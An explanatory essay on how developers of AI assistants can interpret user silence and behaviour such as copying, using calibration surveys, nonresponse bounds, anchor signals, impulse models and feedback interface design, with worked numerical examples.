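Copied answers, long conversations and return visits can each mean several things, so a developer needs another way to find out what users thought. One option is calibration, which means taking a random sample of the answers that got no reaction and separately measuring how many of the users who received them were satisfied.

A developer could use calibration to tell apart the two hypothetical assistants that had the same 14% copy rate. If a survey finds that users liked 65% of the uncopied answers, then they liked 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.65, or 70%, of all answers and copied 0.14/0.70, or 20%, of the answers they liked. If the survey instead finds that users liked 7% of the uncopied answers, that would suggest the assistant is the much worse of the two.

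The calculation assumes that people copy only answers they like. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of AI assistants, and one said they pasted in answers without much thought when short of time. So a developer should also survey some of the users who copied answers.

### Choosing an outside measure

| Measure | What a developer can learn | What remains unknown |
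|---|---|---|
| User survey | Whether the people who reply say they were satisfied | What everyone else thought |
| Trained judges | Whether an answer looks right, for any session in the sample | What the user wanted, if she never wrote it down |
| Later behaviour | Whether users reword the request, delete the work or come back | Why they did so |
| Randomised change | Whether a change to the product altered what users do | Whether users are better off |

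Microsoft relied on judges to measure success in search, while the study of AI overviews relied on a survey.

A randomised test can show whether silence is related to quality. Suppose a developer is testing two versions of an assistant, and judges rate the answers from one much higher. If users copy equally often from both, whether they copy an answer probably has little to do with its quality. If they copy more from the higher-rated version, the developer still needs a survey to find out how many silent users were satisfied.

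### When most users ignore the survey

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 users who didn't react to an answer. Only 200 reply, and 120 of them (60%) say they were satisfied. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 800 were satisfied, to 92%, if all of them were.

The range is 80 points wide because 80% of the users didn't reply. It would be just as wide in a survey of a million users with the same response rate. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that more data can't solve this kind of problem, though better data can reduce it.

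The range is so wide that the survey barely helps to interpret copying. If the copy rate is 14%, users could like 24% of all answers and copy 58% of those, like 93% and copy 15% of those, or anything in between.

According to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), researchers usually get a single number by assuming that the people who didn't reply are like those who did, even though this is implausible for voluntary surveys. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers, but they make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The table shows how much different assumptions, or a follow-up survey, would narrow the range.

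| What the developer assumes or does | Share of silent users who were satisfied |
|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 12% to 92% |
| Assumes that half the missing replies were lost to a random technical fault | 20% to 87% |
| Assumes that non-respondents were no more satisfied than respondents | 12% to 60% |
| Assumes that three quarters of non-respondents are like respondents, and nothing about the rest | 48% to 68% |
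| Follows up 100 random non-respondents, of whom 70 reply and 35 are satisfied | 40% to 64% |
| Assumes that all non-respondents are like respondents | 60% |

The assumption that a fault affected people at random is the easiest to check, because the company may have a record of the fault. If it does, the developer can leave out the 400 people affected and calculate the range from the other 600. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses the same idea in a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing only because of careless data collection.

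It is riskier to assume that non-respondents were no more satisfied than respondents, because some people who had a good experience may see no reason to fill in a form. If so, the true figure could be above 60%.

The fourth row treats the missing replies as a mixture, in which only some people's silence is related to their opinion. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) develops ranges for causal effects in this situation. The developer rarely knows the proportions, but can try several and see whether the decision changes.

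The follow-up is better because it replaces an assumption with data. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) proposes picking non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, such as by paying them. In this example, between 35 and 65 of the 100 were satisfied, depending on how many of the 30 who still didn't reply are. The developer applies that range to all 800 non-respondents and adds the 120 satisfied users from the first survey. With only 100 people, the follow-up also has a sampling error of about four points at each end.

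This works only if people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given the first time. Coppock and colleagues warn that payment, a different way of asking or a delay could change their answers. A week after asking about sourdough, a user may have baked another loaf. Her opinion is then probably a better guide to whether the advice worked, but it isn't comparable with the replies people gave straight after reading.

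A developer can sometimes make a decision without knowing exactly what share of users are satisfied. Manski recommends choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose the developer could replace the current answers with others that would satisfy 50% of users. Keeping the current answers could lose up to 38 percentage points of satisfaction, if they satisfy only 12% of users. Replacing them could lose up to 42 points, if the current answers satisfy 92%. Under Manski's rule, the developer would therefore keep the current answers. The follow-up reduces the worst possible losses to 10 and 14 points but doesn't change the decision.

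### When a calibration goes out of date

A calibration applies only to the product and model that the developer tested. Suppose users like 70% of answers and copy 20% of those and none of the others. They then copy 14% of all answers and like 65% of the uncopied ones. After an update, the copy rate falls to 10%. If the new model is worse and users like only 50% of its answers, they like 44% of the uncopied ones. If the model is just as good but the copy button has become harder to find, they like 67% of the uncopied ones. The developer can't tell which has happened without another survey.

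In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give the example of Twitter, where watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest once videos started playing automatically. They also warn that when a company has optimised for clicks, people may click more for reasons unrelated to value. Training on a signal can therefore make its calibration wrong. A small random survey that runs continuously would catch such changes sooner than a large annual one.

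### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Milli and colleagues calibrate behaviour without a survey. They choose one rare action with a clear meaning, which they call an anchor, and use it to work out what more common actions mean. They tested the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification.

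Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, and users open 4,000 of them. They press "See less often" on 60 of the opened notifications and 40 of the unopened ones. If the developer assumes that half of all notifications are unwanted, each press represents 50 unwanted notifications. That gives 3,000 unwanted notifications among the 4,000 that users opened (75%) and 2,000 among the 6,000 they didn't (33%). Opening a notification would then be a sign that the user didn't want it.

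This is misleading because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. The developer therefore needs to know how often people open notifications they don't want. Milli and colleagues estimated that rate from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed nobody valued. If users opened 20% of those, they opened about 1,000 of the 5,000 unwanted notifications and left 4,000 unopened. They therefore pressed the button on 6% of the unwanted notifications they opened and 1% of those they didn't. Each press then stands for about 17 unwanted notifications in the first group and 100 in the second, as in inverse propensity weighting. By this estimate, 25% of the opened notifications and 67% of the unopened ones were unwanted.

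The same mistake reversed the results on Twitter's data. The table shows the model's estimate of the chance that a user valued a notification, given one action. Without information about any action, the estimate is 50%.

| Action | Model ignores that people open notifications before rejecting them | Model allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
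| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The main test of the corrected figures was whether they looked sensible, and they did. Milli and colleagues didn't compare them with users' own opinions, but recommend doing so as a next step. The assumption about random notifications is also too strong. In the example, if users wanted a fifth of the random notifications and opened 60% of the ones they wanted, the developer would estimate that 35% of opened notifications were unwanted, instead of the true 25%.

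For a chat assistant, the anchor could be a written complaint that an answer is wrong. Users have to read an answer before they can complain about it, so unread answers get no complaints, and a developer who didn't account for this would rank them among the best.

### Whether people want what they choose

Even if a developer knows that a user saw something and ignored it, the user may still have wanted it on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

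In one mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and looks at items one at a time, such as videos in a feed.

1. After each item, there is a probability *q* that her considered side still wants more.
2. There is also a probability *p* that the item appealed to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically.
3. Otherwise, her considered side decides whether to leave.

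Each item is worth *v* on average while she still wants more, and nothing after that. It also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average, she sees 1/(1 − *q*) items that she wants and *p*/(1 − *p*) more on impulse:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| | Items she wants | Extra items on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
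|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Feed that holds her interest longer | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Feed that is harder to put down | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Feed that is harder still to put down | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

Two of the feeds produce sessions of nine items, so the company can't tell them apart by session length, but one gives the user three times as much benefit as the other. If *p* rose, the company would see her sessions get steadily longer until *p* passed about 0.91. The net benefit would then become negative, and her considered side would stop her from visiting at all.

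In this version, leaving is better evidence than staying, because she leaves only when her considered side wants to stop. Ignoring an item is less reliable evidence when she chooses from a menu, as in another version of the model. If any option appeals to her impulsive side, she takes it, and her considered side chooses only if none does. Suppose there are five options, each with a 20% chance of tempting her. The chance that at least one tempts her is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If temptation has nothing to do with value, she passes over the option she would value most in four fifths of those impulsive choices. She therefore ignores the best option just over half the time, even if she looks at all five.

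A student who wants to write better might ask an assistant about an essay and get both a list of weaknesses and a rewrite. If she takes the rewrite and ignores the list, a developer might conclude that she doesn't want criticism.

### When behaviour is the better guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that choosing whatever keeps people longest gives them nearly as much benefit as possible if the items rarely appeal to impulse and are all about equally valuable. The first condition probably holds when someone asks an assistant about a tax form. But the second can still fail, because a company can lengthen sessions by making people work through several instructional videos when a short one would do. An assistant could do the same by spreading an answer over five messages.

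What people say they want can be misleading too. Users may say in a survey that they want sources and caveats, then skip them in every answer. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat what users want on reflection as their real preferences, but people can be wrong about what will help them, or give the answer that sounds best. Asking for longer explanations in a survey also takes little effort, while reading them takes time. Behaviour is probably the better guide when people quickly find out whether they chose well, as when a programmer runs some code. Asking them makes more sense when they are likely to regret a choice later.

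A developer can look for signs of impulse without deciding in advance which side is right. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay, or checking whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the product may be getting harder to put down without getting more useful. A developer could also insert a pause for randomly chosen users. Most people who want to continue will do so, and those continuing on impulse get a chance to leave. But some people may leave because the pause annoys them.

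### Feedback tools that people will use

A developer would have less silence to interpret if more people gave feedback. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed didn't know they could give it. Five of the 16 had little experience using assistants for complex tasks, and abandoning a conversation was especially common among them. One said the assistant had never asked for feedback. Silence from a beginner may therefore be weaker evidence about the answer than silence from someone who often uses the rating buttons.

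The experienced users knew they could correct the assistant but often found it wasn't worth the effort. Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers:

- The assistant loses track of the goal, so the user gives up on correcting it.
- Checking whether an answer is true takes too much work.
- The user can tell that something is wrong but can't explain what.
- The user gives too little detail for the assistant to fix the problem.

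One participant stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. The researchers then built an interface with six features to address these barriers and had 20 people use both it and ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the new interface. The study was small and used set tasks, so the improvement might not last in everyday use.

Frik and colleagues tested a simpler design with 13 eBay users. All 13 noticed thumbs buttons below the AI's output, and a text label made the buttons easier to spot. Most liked having a short list of common problems to choose from. The researchers recommend offering six to eight options and an optional comment box, while letting users send only a thumbs vote. Most participants thought attaching a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother, so a developer who asked only whether people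 liked the idea might have built something few would use.

The researchers had asked participants to report a problem, so the test shows which designs people can understand, not how many would use them unprompted. Frik and colleagues also reviewed existing products and found that companies almost always ask for negative feedback but much less often for positive feedback. When a product invites only complaints, satisfied users have less opportunity to say they are satisfied.

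### Consent to behavioural logging

A company could also learn more about silent users by recording where they look, how they move the mouse and how long they read. This raises a question of consent, because people who read an answer and leave, unlike those who press a thumbs button, may not realize they have told the company anything.

Companies are often unclear even about the data they collect with deliberate feedback. Frik and colleagues found that most of the products they examined didn't explain what would happen to this data. Some showed a privacy notice only after the user pressed the thumbs button, when the product had sometimes already sent the vote. Only two of the 13 participants mentioned that the company might collect data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. If people don't expect this when they submit a form, they are unlikely to expect it when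 they give no feedback at all.

Browsers ask for permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it records mouse movements. When people read long answers, their mouse movements closely follow their reading, so a company could track it without a permission prompt. A line in a long privacy policy would be weak evidence that users had agreed to this, particularly since some of Frik and colleagues' participants said they were unlikely to read even a short notice.

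Asking users for permission to record their reading creates another gap in the data. If 30% agree, the developer has no direct data on the other 70%, who may read differently. The developer could instead pay a small group of volunteers to be recorded and use their data to estimate how far people read answers of different lengths. Nobody else would be recorded, but volunteers who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual.
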